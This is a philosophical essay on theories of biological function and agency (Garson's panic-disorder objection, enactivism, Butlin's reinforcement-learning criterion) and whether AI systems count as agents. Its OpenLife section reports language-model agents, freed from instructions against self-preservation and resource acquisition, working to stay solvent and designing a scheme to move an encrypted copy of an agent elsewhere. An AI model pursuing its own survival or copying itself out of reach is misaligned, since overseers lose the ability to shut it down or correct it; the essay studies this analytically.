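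Schlosser's version of the theory avoids this difficulty. In his version, a trait must cause something that later helps to bring back a trait of the same type, whether in the same body or in a new one. Craig Delancey objected in 2006 that a heart keeping itself going is quite different from one animal's sperm leading to sperm in another, and he proposed a separate definition for each. Saborido and colleagues, who want a single definition, consider whether sperm might serve a larger self-maintaining system, such as the species, but agree with Delancey that a species has no clear boundaries or stable form. They find ecosystems more promising, but decide that their definition doesn't need a larger system of that kind.

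Instead they argue that a parent and its offspring together form one self-maintaining system. An animal replaces its matter and changes its shape as it grows. If we counted each stage of its life as a separate system, one system would produce the heart and another would benefit from it, and nothing would maintain *itself*. We count the stages as one system because each passes its organisation to the next through a material connection. Parents pass their organisation to their offspring in the same way, since the sperm and egg are parts of the parents that become parts of the offspring. By the same reasoning, the parents and offspring are one system, and the sperm both contribute to it and come from it.

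This criterion also makes two candle flames one system if someone lights the second from the first. That is harmless, because the account assigns no functions to flames. A more troubling problem is that Saborido and colleagues call the choice between the animal and the longer-lasting system a matter of "zooming", which depends on what we want to explain. The account was meant to identify functions without relying on an observer's interests.

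Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that this solution brings selection history back in. They take the longer-lasting system to be a lineage, such as a line of donkeys. A donkey's semen then meets the first condition because semen has helped donkeys in that line reproduce, and it meets the second because the line produces it. But this amounts to saying that the semen exists because semen helped the donkey's ancestors reproduce, which is a historical account of its function. If they are right, the organisational account has the same fault that its defenders criticise in the selected-effects theory.

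Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that closure is a pattern of dependence with no direction in time. In a mammal, the heart helps to maintain the lungs a moment later, and the lungs then help to maintain the heart. We can describe the two as depending on each other only if we treat the earlier and later heart as the same and ignore when each did its work. Mossio and Saborido treat semen the same way across generations. Past, present and future contributions can all belong to the pattern, so a trait doesn't need a history to have a function. They even allow for functions that a trait performs only once in the history of life.

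This answers the charge that functions must lie in the past, but the donkeys are still a problem. Suppose a donkey mates with a mare and fathers a mule. Mules are nearly always sterile, so the chain that should lead from semen back to semen ends with the mule. It would be odd to conclude that the donkey's semen had no function, when it would have had one if he had mated with a female donkey. Mossio and Saborido could say that it has a function because it resembles semen that did take part in a complete cycle. That is reasonable, but it is the same answer they gave for the weak heart, and it takes the standard from other animals.

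### Garson's panic system

Garson grants that hearts and sperm fit some version of the theory. His complaint is that other things fit it as well. His argument runs as follows:

1. On the basic organisational theory, a part has a function if what it does for an organised system helps the part itself to persist, or helps its kind to multiply.
2. Boorse's leaking hose seems to meet this condition, and the leak has no function, so the theory needs a further condition.
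3. Panic disorder meets two of the proposed further conditions, Schlosser's complexity and Mossio and colleagues' differentiation.
4. The parts of panic disorder do not have functions just because they help to keep it going.
5. A third proposal, McLaughlin's requirement that the activity benefit the system, is not naturalistic.
6. So none of these conditions saves the theory.

The psychologist David Clark proposed this account of panic disorder in the 1980s. Someone feels light-headed in a yoga posture and takes this as the start of a heart attack. The fear makes them more alert to their body, so they notice more odd sensations, and the fear grows into a panic attack. The attack makes another more likely in at least two ways. The person worries about having another and so watches for unusual sensations, which can start the same process. They also stop doing yoga, so they never find out that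 the posture is harmless.

Schlosser's condition is the ability to keep going by different means. Garson illustrates it with the mimic octopus, which can look like a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake, depending on the situation. He argues that panic disorder is complex in this sense because both vigilance and avoidance lead to further attacks. This is not quite enough, because two causes can work side by side without either replacing the other. Garson's description doesn't establish whether the disorder would continue if a therapist ended the avoidance by persuading the patient to go back to yoga, though it is easy to imagine that vigilance alone could be enough.

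Garson identifies the differentiated parts as vigilance, false beliefs and the attacks themselves. Vigilance leads to attacks, the beliefs lead to avoidance, and attacks strengthen both the vigilance and the beliefs. These parts do different things and depend on one another, as the differentiation condition seems to require. They are psychological states rather than organs, but Garson doesn't think this matters, because some brain mechanism must underlie each of them.

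### Whether panic disorder maintains itself

Mossio and colleagues have a good reason to reject the third step. In their sense, a self-maintaining system helps to sustain the flow of energy and matter without which it would break down. Boorse's leak does not do this, since a hole in a hose needs no energy and will stay until somebody mends it. A false belief seems to persist in much the same way, because avoidance keeps away the evidence that would correct it. The brain does use energy to store the belief, but the heart, lungs and gut supply that energy, and panic attacks don't help them.

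Garson could reply that the flame doesn't make its own wax either. Mossio and colleagues say that a system maintains itself only relative to an environment, and that it need only help to sustain some of the conditions it depends on. Perhaps panic disorder depends on the patient's brain as the flame depends on the candle. Vigilance may also fade unless new attacks renew it, and if so, that part of the disorder at least is more like a flame than a hole. A strict rule about energy would also exclude viruses, which have no metabolism of their own and rely on their hosts for energy, but Garson is surely right that parts of viruses can have functions.

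A defender could also require a part to contribute to the survival of the whole organism, which would exclude panic disorder because it doesn't usually help people survive. Garson replies that this defeats the theory's purpose, which was to describe organised systems in general, and points out that its proponents suggest parts of ecosystems can have functions. But an ecosystem contains organisms, while panic disorder occurs inside one, so a defender can accept that a forest maintains itself without saying the same of every vicious circle in a patient's life.

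But defenders can't exclude everything smaller than an organism, because their favourite example is the cell, and many cells are parts of animals. They need to explain why a liver cell qualifies and panic disorder doesn't. The best explanation is that a cell uses energy to rebuild its own membrane and proteins, which would otherwise decay, while panic disorder mostly changes how existing parts of the brain behave. That difference seems real, but it would be more convincing if Mossio and colleagues had included it in their three conditions, rather than only in their description of self-maintenance.

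Moreno and Mossio later distinguished the processes that make up an organism from those that regulate them, which suggests another reply. Vigilance might be working normally as a response to danger and still be dysfunctional by the standards of the processes that should switch it off when there is no danger. This explains why panic is bad for the patient, but it doesn't show that vigilance has no function *for the panic disorder*, which is the function Garson thinks the theory has to accept.

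Some defenders may prefer to treat closure as a guide to building models of organisms rather than as a definition. A model can be useful even if it also fits some things that aren't organisms. This position resembles Clark's view about ecology and has the same limitation.

### McLaughlin's requirement of a benefit

On McLaughlin's account, a part has a function only if what it does benefits some system and, by doing so, helps to produce the part again. He added the benefit requirement partly because of Bedau's clay crystals, since nothing can be good or bad for a crystal. The requirement excludes the hose for the same reason.

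Garson objects that the notion of a good is a value, and that many philosophers expect a naturalistic theory to do without values. He adds that, as far as he knows, McLaughlin does not analyze at length what it is for a system to have a good. But Saborido and colleagues quote a passage in which McLaughlin at least begins such an analysis. He says that the characteristic activity of an organism is to reproduce itself, which includes continually rebuilding itself as well as having offspring, so whatever is good for this activity is good for the organism. McLaughlin adds that even a non-living system could have a good if it reproduced itself.

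This largely answers Garson's complaint, because we can find out whether something rebuilds itself without first deciding what is valuable. But it also weakens the requirement, because if panic disorder reproduces itself, it has a good too, and vigilance benefits it. To avoid this, McLaughlin would have to deny that panic disorder reproduces itself in the right sense, and he would then need the same distinction between rebuilding and merely recurring that Mossio and colleagues need.

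### Tumours and the meaning of dysfunction

Garson's willingness to grant functions to parts of tumours seems to weaken his fourth step. Tumours, like panic disorder, harm the patient and keep themselves going. He treats the two differently because cancer cells undergo selection. They vary, and the ones that survive the body's defences multiply. During immune therapy, a tumour can change which proteins its cells make, becoming more resistant. Garson knows of nothing similar in panic disorder, but says he would be inclined to grant it functions if it developed new variations that defeated new therapies.

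Saborido and colleagues take the opposite view of tumours. They deny that cancerous traits have functions, since these traits work against the organism, and count this as an advantage of their account. Here selected-effects theorists ascribe functions more freely. But a cancer cell's membrane helps to maintain the cell, the cell produces the membrane, and the cell has many other parts with different jobs. The three conditions therefore seem to give the membrane a function for the cell, even if the cell harms the patient.

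Garson has a good reason to distinguish tumours from panic disorder by selection, but someone who denies that functions depend on selection won't accept it. He therefore also appeals, as he does with rocks, to the way scientists talk. Researchers almost always describe panic disorder as involving dysfunction. Yet doctors also regard cancer as a disease, and Garson doesn't conclude that the parts of a tumour have no functions for the tumour. Researchers' descriptions of panic disorder show that something has gone wrong in the patient, and an organisational theorist can accept that.

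Chen (2024), in *Two dimensions of the biological function debate*, doubts that biologists' usage should always settle what has a function. Mossio and colleagues worked hard to show that sperm have a function, because biologists say they do. Chen asks what would follow if they had kept their narrower account of 2009 and denied that sperm have one. Garson agrees that philosophers need not always follow scientists. He also fairly points out that organisational theorists can't object to his use of a counterexample, because they rely on the same kind of judgement when they exclude flames and hoses.

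Garson's own generalised theory may give a function to part of panic disorder. A person who avoids yoga feels relief, and so learns to avoid it again. If trial-and-error learning creates functions, as Garson holds, then avoidance can acquire the function of relieving fear. Avoidance also prolongs the disorder, but that would not be its function, since people learn to avoid yoga because doing so relieves their fear, not because it prolongs the disorder.

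## Agency as distinct from self-maintenance

Even if panic disorder keeps itself going, as Garson thinks, nobody would conclude that it is an agent that wants the patient to have another attack. The organisational account doesn't imply that the disorder is an agent, because the account is a theory of functions, but many people who work on self-maintenance hope to use self-maintenance to explain agency too. The system-property theory relies instead on persistence and plasticity, which a system can have without maintaining itself.

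A homing missile is plastic and persistent with respect to hitting an aircraft, because it can approach from many directions and turns when the aircraft turns. This behavior doesn't maintain the missile, which is destroyed if it succeeds. A candle flame does keep itself burning, but in only one way. It can't move to another candle when the wax runs out, and in stale air it burns more weakly instead of finding fresher air. A bacterium maintains itself and has some plasticity, since it makes its way towards food from many places, even after a current has carried it off.

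| System | Plastic and persistent? | Keeps itself going? | Does its plasticity help to keep it going? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | yes | no | no |
| Candle flame | hardly | yes | no |
| Homing torpedo with a diesel engine | yes | its engine does, while the fuel lasts | no |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes |

A definition of agency that combines plastic behaviour with self-maintenance should require that the behaviour help the system maintain itself, as swimming towards food helps a bacterium. Otherwise, a system could qualify by having both properties coincidentally. A running diesel engine sustains itself much as a flame does, because each cycle drives the compression that ignites the fuel for the next. A homing torpedo with such an engine steers flexibly and contains a self-sustaining process, but the steering doesn't help keep the engine running.

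Some disorders still seem to qualify as agents. Someone addicted to a drug will find a new dealer when the police arrest the old one, and will borrow or steal when money runs out. This behaviour is very plastic, and each dose strengthens the addiction that drives it. If the addiction is a system, it maintains itself by plastic behaviour. But the person finds the new dealer, not the addiction. Even the stricter proposal therefore fails unless we can say which system is acting.

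### What enactive theorists add

Enactivism is the view that minds arise from the activity by which living things sustain themselves in their surroundings. Its founders began with autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a system such as a cell continually makes its own parts. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005) that self-production distinguishes a living cell from a dead one but doesn't explain how some conditions can be better than others for a cell that is still alive.

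Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to respond when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and to change direction before it reaches them. Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10 units. If the store falls from 50 to 20 and the cell does nothing, it has survived, but it hasn't treated 20 as worse than 50. An adaptive cell would respond to the fall before the store reached 10, perhaps by moving elsewhere.

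In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of agency that Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes as the most widely used enactivist one. It has three conditions, which are each necessary and together sufficient:

1. Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so its boundary doesn't depend on an observer.
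2. Normativity: the conditions of the system's own existence set the standards for its activity.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, more than they regulate it.

The missile meets at most the third condition, because its makers decide what belongs to it and what counts as success. The flame arguably meets the first two, but it does little to regulate its surroundings. A bacterium seems to meet all three. Addiction fails the first, since only a psychologist's description separates it from the rest of the person's brain and behaviour.

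A flame affects its exchanges with its surroundings by drawing in air, so the third condition needs to be more precise. Mark Bickhard's distinction between self-maintenance and recursive self-maintenance helps. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) explains that a recursively self-maintaining system can switch between ways of interacting as conditions change. Each way works only in certain conditions, so the system can switch to the wrong one. A bacterium, for example, switches between swimming straight and tumbling, but a flame has only one way of interacting.

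López-Díaz and Gershenson themselves ask for more. On their view, a self-maintaining system is goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable, meaning able to go on existing. It is an agent only if it also contains a structure of its own making that adjusts its behaviour to possible futures. They suggest measuring this with two quantities. The first is a gain in prediction,

*G*_pred = *L*₀ − *L*₁.

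*L*₀ is the error in predicting the system's future viability from its present surroundings and reactions. *L*₁ is the error when the prediction also uses an internal variable. The second quantity, *G*_int, is the decline in the system's life-preserving behaviour when an experimenter disrupts that variable, after allowing for the general damage the disruption does. Evidence of anticipation requires both quantities, because an internal variable might predict the future without affecting behaviour, or affect behaviour as ordinary feedback does.

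In *E. coli*, a natural candidate for this variable is the chemical memory that lets the bacterium compare the current concentration of a substance with its concentration a few seconds earlier. But a missile that calculates where an aircraft will be also has an internal variable that predicts the future and guides its steering. The missile anticipates the future at least as well as the bacterium does, but López-Díaz and Gershenson would still exclude it for its lack of self-maintenance, because it doesn't build or repair its own computer.

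### Goals within a web of habits

Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour as well as to the body. A habit maintains itself because it grows stronger each time someone acts on it. But they think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, which seems a good description of addiction. In their view, an agent's identity arises only when many habits depend on one another.

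They also explain why a goal can't be just the state in which behaviour ends up. If it were, nothing could fail to reach its goal, and every organism's ultimate goal would be to die. Goals also disappear once we achieve them. Someone who has had a drink stops looking for one, whereas the bottom of a bowl keeps attracting a marble that has already reached it.

Barandiaran and Rama propose that goals are second-order constraints. Habits and skills constrain a person's movements, and a goal in turn constrains which habits and skills the person uses. To illustrate how a goal can guide behaviour and then disappear, they imagine a ball on an elastic blanket. The ball rolls into a hollow, changing the blanket's shape as it moves, and other things can also push or pull on the blanket. Agency lies in shaping the blanket, not in the ball, and the blanket takes a new shape once the ball has settled.

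Goals on this account are nested. In one example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite tall glass, and so needs both the drink and the glass. There is no ginger ale in the fridge or the pantry, so the guest tries a shop and then a café. If the café had none either, the guest would have to give up on ginger ale and find another way to serve a higher goal, such as feeling at ease at the party. The highest goal is to maintain the whole web of habits.

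To count as goal-directed, behaviour must meet three requirements, some of which concern what the agent would do if things went differently:

1. The goal shapes how the behaviour begins. If someone out for a walk finds a 50-euro note, finding it wasn't the goal of the walk, although picking it up is the goal of bending down.
2. The agent compensates for disturbances, and changes its method when something blocks its way.
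3. The behaviour ends in a way that makes sense given the goal. After succeeding, the agent moves on to something else. After failing, it adjusts its attempt, tries another method or turns to a different goal that fits its others.

The second requirement is close to persistence and plasticity. The third requirement is the main addition, and it excludes a faulty washing machine that repeats its cycle forever.

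Barandiaran and Rama test the account on a well-known mistake that infants make between 8 and 12 months of age. An experimenter hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches, and after a few seconds the infant reaches for A. More trials at A make the mistake more likely. Infants who stand instead of sitting for the trials at B do much better, which suggests that the mistake depends partly on a habit of posture and movement. Barandiaran and Rama interpret the mistake as the habit of reaching for A interfering with the infant's goal of getting the toy.

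This accounts well for failure, which was a serious problem for the system-property theory. Infants look towards the people around them more often after searching in the wrong place, and they usually repeat the mistake for five to seven trials before correcting it. Both findings suggest that the outcome matters to the infant. There is less evidence that infants try another method. Barandiaran and Rama claim that some go straight from A to B, but their only support is what psychologists have told them privately.

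The experiments also provide little support for the top level of the hierarchy. An infant's search would begin, adjust and end in the same way whether or not it helped to maintain a web of habits. Barandiaran and Rama need the top level to explain why failure matters to the infant. But that level also has to cover people who die for a cause, and they presumably maintain their identity rather than their bodies. If identity can be whatever a person consistently acts on, almost any consistent behaviour will count as self-maintenance.

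### Bacteria and the free-energy principle

Bacterial chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria in response to chemicals, is a difficult case for these requirements. *E. coli* compensates for disturbances, because it resumes its slow progress up a gradient after a current moves it. But it swims whether or not there is food, so the gradient only changes how long each straight run lasts and doesn't start the behaviour. It has no other way of climbing the gradient, and if something blocks its path it tumbles until it happens to face a clear direction. When it reaches the highest concentration, it carries on swimming and tumbling instead of turning to something else.

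Failure also does little to change how a bacterium swims. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food. It doesn't quickly learn to swim elsewhere when they fail to nourish it, so its behaviour resembles the blind repetition that Barandiaran and Rama exclude. Over a longer period, it can switch to digesting a different sugar when its preferred one runs out. But that is a change in its metabolism, and Barandiaran and Rama connect behavioural goals with nerves and muscles. They could say that a bacterium has biological norms but no goals of this kind. That would be surprising, because enactivists have often used a bacterium swimming towards sugar as their simplest example of an agent.

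Karl Friston's free-energy principle attracts the opposite criticism, that it ascribes too much to anything that endures. In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston argued that a system will behave as if it were making inferences about its surroundings and acting on them if it keeps returning to a limited range of states and has a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates its inside from its outside. López-Díaz and Gershenson reply that pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit this description. They add that a Markov blanket is part of a statistical model, so it can't explain why a boundary exists, whereas a cell builds and repairs its own membrane. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues, 2018) had already distinguished the "mere" active inference of coupled pendulums from the adaptive kind that organisms perform, which takes account of what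 their future actions would lead to. This distinction is reasonable, but it separates organisms from pendulums by adding a condition, so the general principle alone isn't enough to determine which enduring things are agents.

### What is at stake for a machine

Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros (2025) applied the three 2009 conditions for agency to large language models and concluded that they are not agents. A language model is not the product of its own activity, because its developers train it, and its conversations don't normally change it. It doesn't set its own norms, and it usually acts only when somebody prompts it. Running the model in a loop with tools weakens only the last point, because the system can then act for long periods without a new prompt.

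*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that an AI system's norms come from people, who choose the labels that count as correct for a classifier, the target state or cost function for a planner, and the reward function for a system that learns from reward. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the contrast between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose to Aristotle and Kant. A knife's purpose comes from its maker or user, whereas organisms direct their own activity towards growth, reproduction and survival. Nahas argues that the cybernetic theory of the 1940s left out the agent whose goal it was supposed to explain.

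But the fact that a goal came from outside a system doesn't prove that it isn't the system's own. Children get many of their goals from their parents, and birds don't choose to want nests. A better argument concerns what the system has at stake. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) observes that a thermostat has nothing at stake, because it keeps working as a thermostat whether we raise or lower its set temperature. A human body that began to regulate itself at 45°C would soon die.

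Engineers can build machines that seem to have a stake in their own continued operation. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an autonomous car that needs fuel and maintenance and acts to get them. The paper treats these needs as prerequisites for the car's goals rather than as goals themselves. The car keeps itself running in order to drive, whereas on an enactivist view an organism's goals ultimately serve its continued existence.

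*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) goes much further, presenting a software machine that makes and installs its own parts. The design comes from John von Neumann's theoretical self-reproducing machine of 1948, which contains a description of itself. One component builds whatever the description specifies, and another copies the description into the new machine. Xie adds a language model that writes new components and a compiler that checks them before the machine installs them. Descendants inherit the new components and can also inherit a revised version of the software that runs the machine.

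This comes quite close to closure, as each part helps to produce others. But the computer that runs the machine and the language model that the software calls over a network are both outside it. And while a cell soon ceases to exist if it stops rebuilding itself, the files that describe Xie's machine would remain in storage if it did nothing for a year.

### The OpenLife experiment

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent's existence depend on its own activity. They ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each agent had a long-term memory, access to online services and a schedule that activated it regularly. It could also rewrite the text files that described who it was and how it should act. None of the agents had an assigned task. Every model call cost money from the agent's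 budget, and Masumori and colleagues counted an agent as dead when its money ran out.

Self-maintenance in this experiment therefore meant staying within the budget and, if possible, earning more. The agents responded to the pressure by saving, waiting and changing strategy. Early on, the first agent, later called sami, woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. Masumori and colleagues lengthened the interval, and the agent then rewrote its description of itself as a message to "the next self who wakes up". In mid-June it sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned independently.

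That $5 sale was far too small to support it. The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May, Masumori and colleagues paid a basic income of $15 a day, or over $500 by mid-June. At that rate, the sale would have covered eight hours. The researchers observe that a language model that solves a problem well when someone assigns it is much weaker at finding and solving the problems that affect its own survival.

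The agents did become more active without prompting. Masumori and colleagues examined about 10,500 messages and classed a message as spontaneous if nobody else had written in the preceding 15 minutes. Such messages were rare at first but later became the majority. Most of the increase came after the researchers changed the agents' instructions in late April. The original instructions described the agent as an assistant that must not "pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". The researchers removed this and described the agent as artificial life living in the real world. They made other changes during the same period and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new description from behaviour that emerged by itself. They also don't claim to have achieved closure or autopoiesis.

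### Being told to survive and having to

An agent told to keep itself running is different from one whose existence depends on what it does. To help distinguish them, we could test whether the system still tries to preserve itself after we remove the instruction, and whether it still exists after we stop its activity.

A bacterium has no instructions to delete, and it breaks down if its activity stops for good. A language model told to avoid shutdown may stop resisting once we delete that instruction, and its weights will stay on the disk even if it never runs again. Changing the OpenLife agents' instructions seems to have changed their behaviour, but this evidence is only suggestive. The result for stopping their activity is clearer. Unlike a bacterium or a flame, these agents could have survived most easily by doing nothing, because each call costs money. An agent that hardly ever woke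 would have spent almost nothing, and after 9 May the basic income would have kept it solvent indefinitely.

Something can maintain itself even if others pay for what it needs. Keepers feed a zoo lion, but it must still digest the food and rebuild its tissues, which nobody can do for it. The OpenLife agents write their own memories and policies, which is a little like rebuilding, but they do nothing to maintain the models and computers they depend on. A bankrupt agent's files would also survive, so its owners could restart it. The agents also designed a scheme for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to safety once the others had agreed that its host was dead.

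López-Díaz and Gershenson offer a way to put a number on this kind of dependence. Their semantic closure index considers the parts of a system that connect signals to effects, and asks what share of them the system maintains for itself:

SCI = Σ *W*ᵢ*m*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ *W*ᵢ.

Here *W*ᵢ is the importance of part *i* to the system's survival. *m*ᵢ is 1 if the system maintains that part, and *f*ᵢ is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the link between signal and effect. Each is otherwise 0. If an OpenLife agent's language model has a weight of 8, its memory and policy files have a weight of 2, and the agent maintains only the files, its index is 2/10, or 0.2. A thermostat would score 0, and a cell that maintained all the relevant parts would score 1. The agent's weights are invented, and the result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we counted the engineers and data centres as parts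 of the system, the score would be close to 1. López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest reporting the evidence for each part separately, which makes such choices easier to see.

### Agency without biology

Enactivists disagree about whether a machine could ever meet their conditions. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), the strongest versions connect autonomy to metabolism, so current artificial systems can't be autonomous, while softer versions allow synthetic kinds of self-maintenance. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats the capacity to sustain oneself as a precondition for everything else in organisms, but not necessarily in artificial systems.

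Other theorists don't make self-maintenance a condition of agency. Fourie describes the philosopher Christian List's view that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Biological, social and electronic systems could all qualify, and List thinks firms, courts and states already do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as a kind of goal-directed computation, without any biological condition. It requires an agent to run for long periods and accumulate experience, but not to keep itself in existence.

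A charity set up to close once it has eradicated a disease supports List's side. It can change its methods when they fail, yet it will cease to exist if it succeeds. An enactivist might answer that the charity's agency comes from the people who work there. Manuel Velasquez argued similarly that a company's actions always originate in its members. This answer is less convincing for a language-model agent. People built it and may have given it its task, but when it finds a way round an obstacle, there may be nobody who chose that route.

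Knowing whether a system maintains itself also doesn't help us much to predict whether it will look for another route. A flame needs wax to keep burning but doesn't look for more, while a missile turns to follow its target although its survival doesn't depend on reaching it. Self-maintenance matters more to whether anything can be good or bad for a machine. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), which is about consciousness, suggests a relevant contrast between systems that build up a history that affects how they respond later and systems that don't. A thermostat has no such history, so we lose nothing by replacing it with an equivalent one. An OpenLife agent does have one, but someone can copy it too.

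List's definition can also be applied too freely. A thermostat seems to meet it, since it has a state that varies with the room's temperature, a setting that fixes what the temperature should be, and a heater with which to act. List treats firms as agents because social scientists can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, whereas we can explain a thermostat by its wiring. That difference may be enough to exclude thermostats. But engineers can also describe every calculation in a language model, so to count the model as an agent on these grounds, we would have to show that such a description leaves something about its behaviour unexplained.

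## Goals and functions acquired through machine learning

Few AI systems rebuild themselves, but most are trained with feedback that strengthens some ways of responding and weakens others. Garson holds that learning can give a function to an infant's piercing cry. If so, training may give functions to the parts of a neural network. Whether it can also give the whole network a goal may depend on the kind of training.

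### Dretske's three conditions

Fred Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought comes to govern behaviour through learning. As Butlin sets out the theory, an output of type B is an action if three conditions hold:

1. Internal states of some type R are correlated with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state.
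3. It learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

For the bird that learns to eat red pellets, E is the presence of a red pellet, R is the state that pellets produce in its visual system, and B is pecking. An agent is a system that performs actions in this sense.

Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it isn't clear why learning must set up the connection, when evolution or a designer could do so too. Butlin's first answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and some plants would be agents. The scarlet gilia's flowers, for example, change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season. Butlin calls this answer unsatisfying, and it does look like a condition added to remove a counterexample. He finds some further support in the idea that agents are partly independent of what their designers knew, since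 learning provides this independence.

But many systems that learn don't seem to be agents either. AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it gave every category a probability, and an algorithm then adjusted the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to make the correct label more likely. After enough images, some pattern of activity in the network was correlated with pictures of pandas and made the network answer "panda". The network learned this response because of that correlation, so it meets all three conditions. Butlin thinks it has the function of classifying images, as the heart has the function of pumping, but pursues no goal.

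Much simpler programs also meet Dretske's conditions. An ice-cream seller could use the same kind of algorithm to fit a straight line, which has only two adjustable numbers, to past temperatures and sales. The program's temperature reading correlates with the weather, and because of this the program learns to forecast high sales when the reading is high. Anyone who accepts AlexNet as an agent because it meets the conditions must apparently accept this program as one too.

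### Learning that takes account of later rewards

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct output for each input. Its answers don't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and then receives a numerical reward and a new input that depends partly on its action. It never receives the correct action itself. An action that brings no immediate reward may still be necessary to reach a state where high rewards are available.

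DQN learned to play Atari games this way. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen, its outputs were moves such as pressing a joystick button, and its reward was the score. It reached human-level performance, but engineers had to train it separately on each game. When they trained it on a new game, it lost the ability to play the previous one.

DQN relies on a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of the error

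*R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*).

*R* is the reward just received. Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the current estimate of the value of the best action in the new state. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a player starts next to a coin and a ladder. Taking the coin gives 1 point and ends the game. Climbing the ladder gives no points but leads to a room with a chest, and opening the chest gives 10 points and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, let each update change the estimate by half the error, and let all the estimates start at 0. In its first two games, the program happens to climb the ladder and open the chest.

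| Game | Action | Reward | Best estimate in the new state | Old estimate | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | climb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | open chest | 10 | none (game over) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | climb | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | open chest | 10 | none (game over) | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

After the first game, the program's estimate for climbing is still 0. In the second game, climbing again brings no reward, but it leads to a state whose best action now has an estimate of 5. The error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate for climbing rises to 2.25. This is more than the coin is worth, so a program that chooses the action with the highest estimate will now climb. After many more games, the estimates approach 10 for the chest and 9 for the ladder.

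Supervised learning could produce the same choices if somebody labelled the first screen "climb" and the second "open chest". But the program would learn each answer separately, regardless of what climbing leads to, and it would learn to take the coin just as readily if that were the label.

Butlin builds his criterion on this difference. An entity is an agent if and only if:

1. At least some of its outputs depend on its inputs because of a process that involves learning.
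2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and it functions to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction, such as whole games.

He intends the criterion to cover goals as well, so that all agents have goals and nothing else does. Functions require less, since a feature of a system acquires one whenever feedback preserves the feature because of its effects. Both AlexNet and DQN therefore have many parts with functions. A goal belongs to the whole system, because it is the whole system that interacts with its surroundings over an episode.

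The criterion refers to functions, so it needs a theory of function. Butlin recognises that something doesn't have a function just because it persists through its effects, since Boorse's leaking hose does that without having one. He follows Nicholas Shea, who lists natural selection and learning from feedback as processes that create functions, partly because both enable complex systems to bring about outcomes robustly. This excludes the hose, though more by listing accepted processes than by identifying a single principle behind them.

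### Verdicts on other programs

| System | Has it learned? | Do its outputs affect its later inputs? | Did its learning take account of this? | Is it an agent, for Butlin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot programmed for one maze | no | yes | no | no |
| AlexNet | yes | no | no | no |
| Bandit solver | yes | no | no | generally not |
| DQN | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DQN after its training has stopped | yes | yes | yes | yes |
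| Supervised copy of DQN | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model trained only to predict text | yes | in use, but not in training | no | no |

A bandit problem is named after a slot machine with several levers. Each lever pays out at a different rate, and the solver must learn which one pays best. Butlin sees no instrumental behaviour here, because pulling a lever doesn't change what the levers will pay next time. But the better solvers do seem to behave instrumentally. They may pull an unfamiliar lever that will probably pay less, because what they learn could improve their later choices and so their later rewards. Butlin says only that bandit solvers aren't *generally* agents, which may allow for these exceptions.

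The requirement of learning also excludes programs that plan with a model of the environment supplied by their programmers. By this requirement, a traditional chess program, whose rules and strategy were written by people, has no goal of winning, even though it will find another line of attack if its opponent blocks the first. This result is strange for someone who wants to predict what the program will do. Butlin excludes such planners because they have little autonomy. They do depend on their programmers' knowledge, but they can still get around obstacles.

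His verdict on systems that no longer learn raises the opposite worry. Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because its earlier learning explains what it does now. Imagine a thermostat that learns by reinforcement when to start heating a house. It is rewarded for a warm kitchen at seven and penalized for wasted fuel, and it settles on starting at five. Butlin's criterion makes it an agent. This is defensible while the thermostat is learning, since it would find a new time if the owner installed thicker insulation. But suppose the manufacturer turns off the learning and leaves only the rule the thermostat learned, and the house next door has a timer that someone set to five by hand. By Butlin's criterion, only the thermostat has a goal, although the two devices now behave identically in all circumstances.

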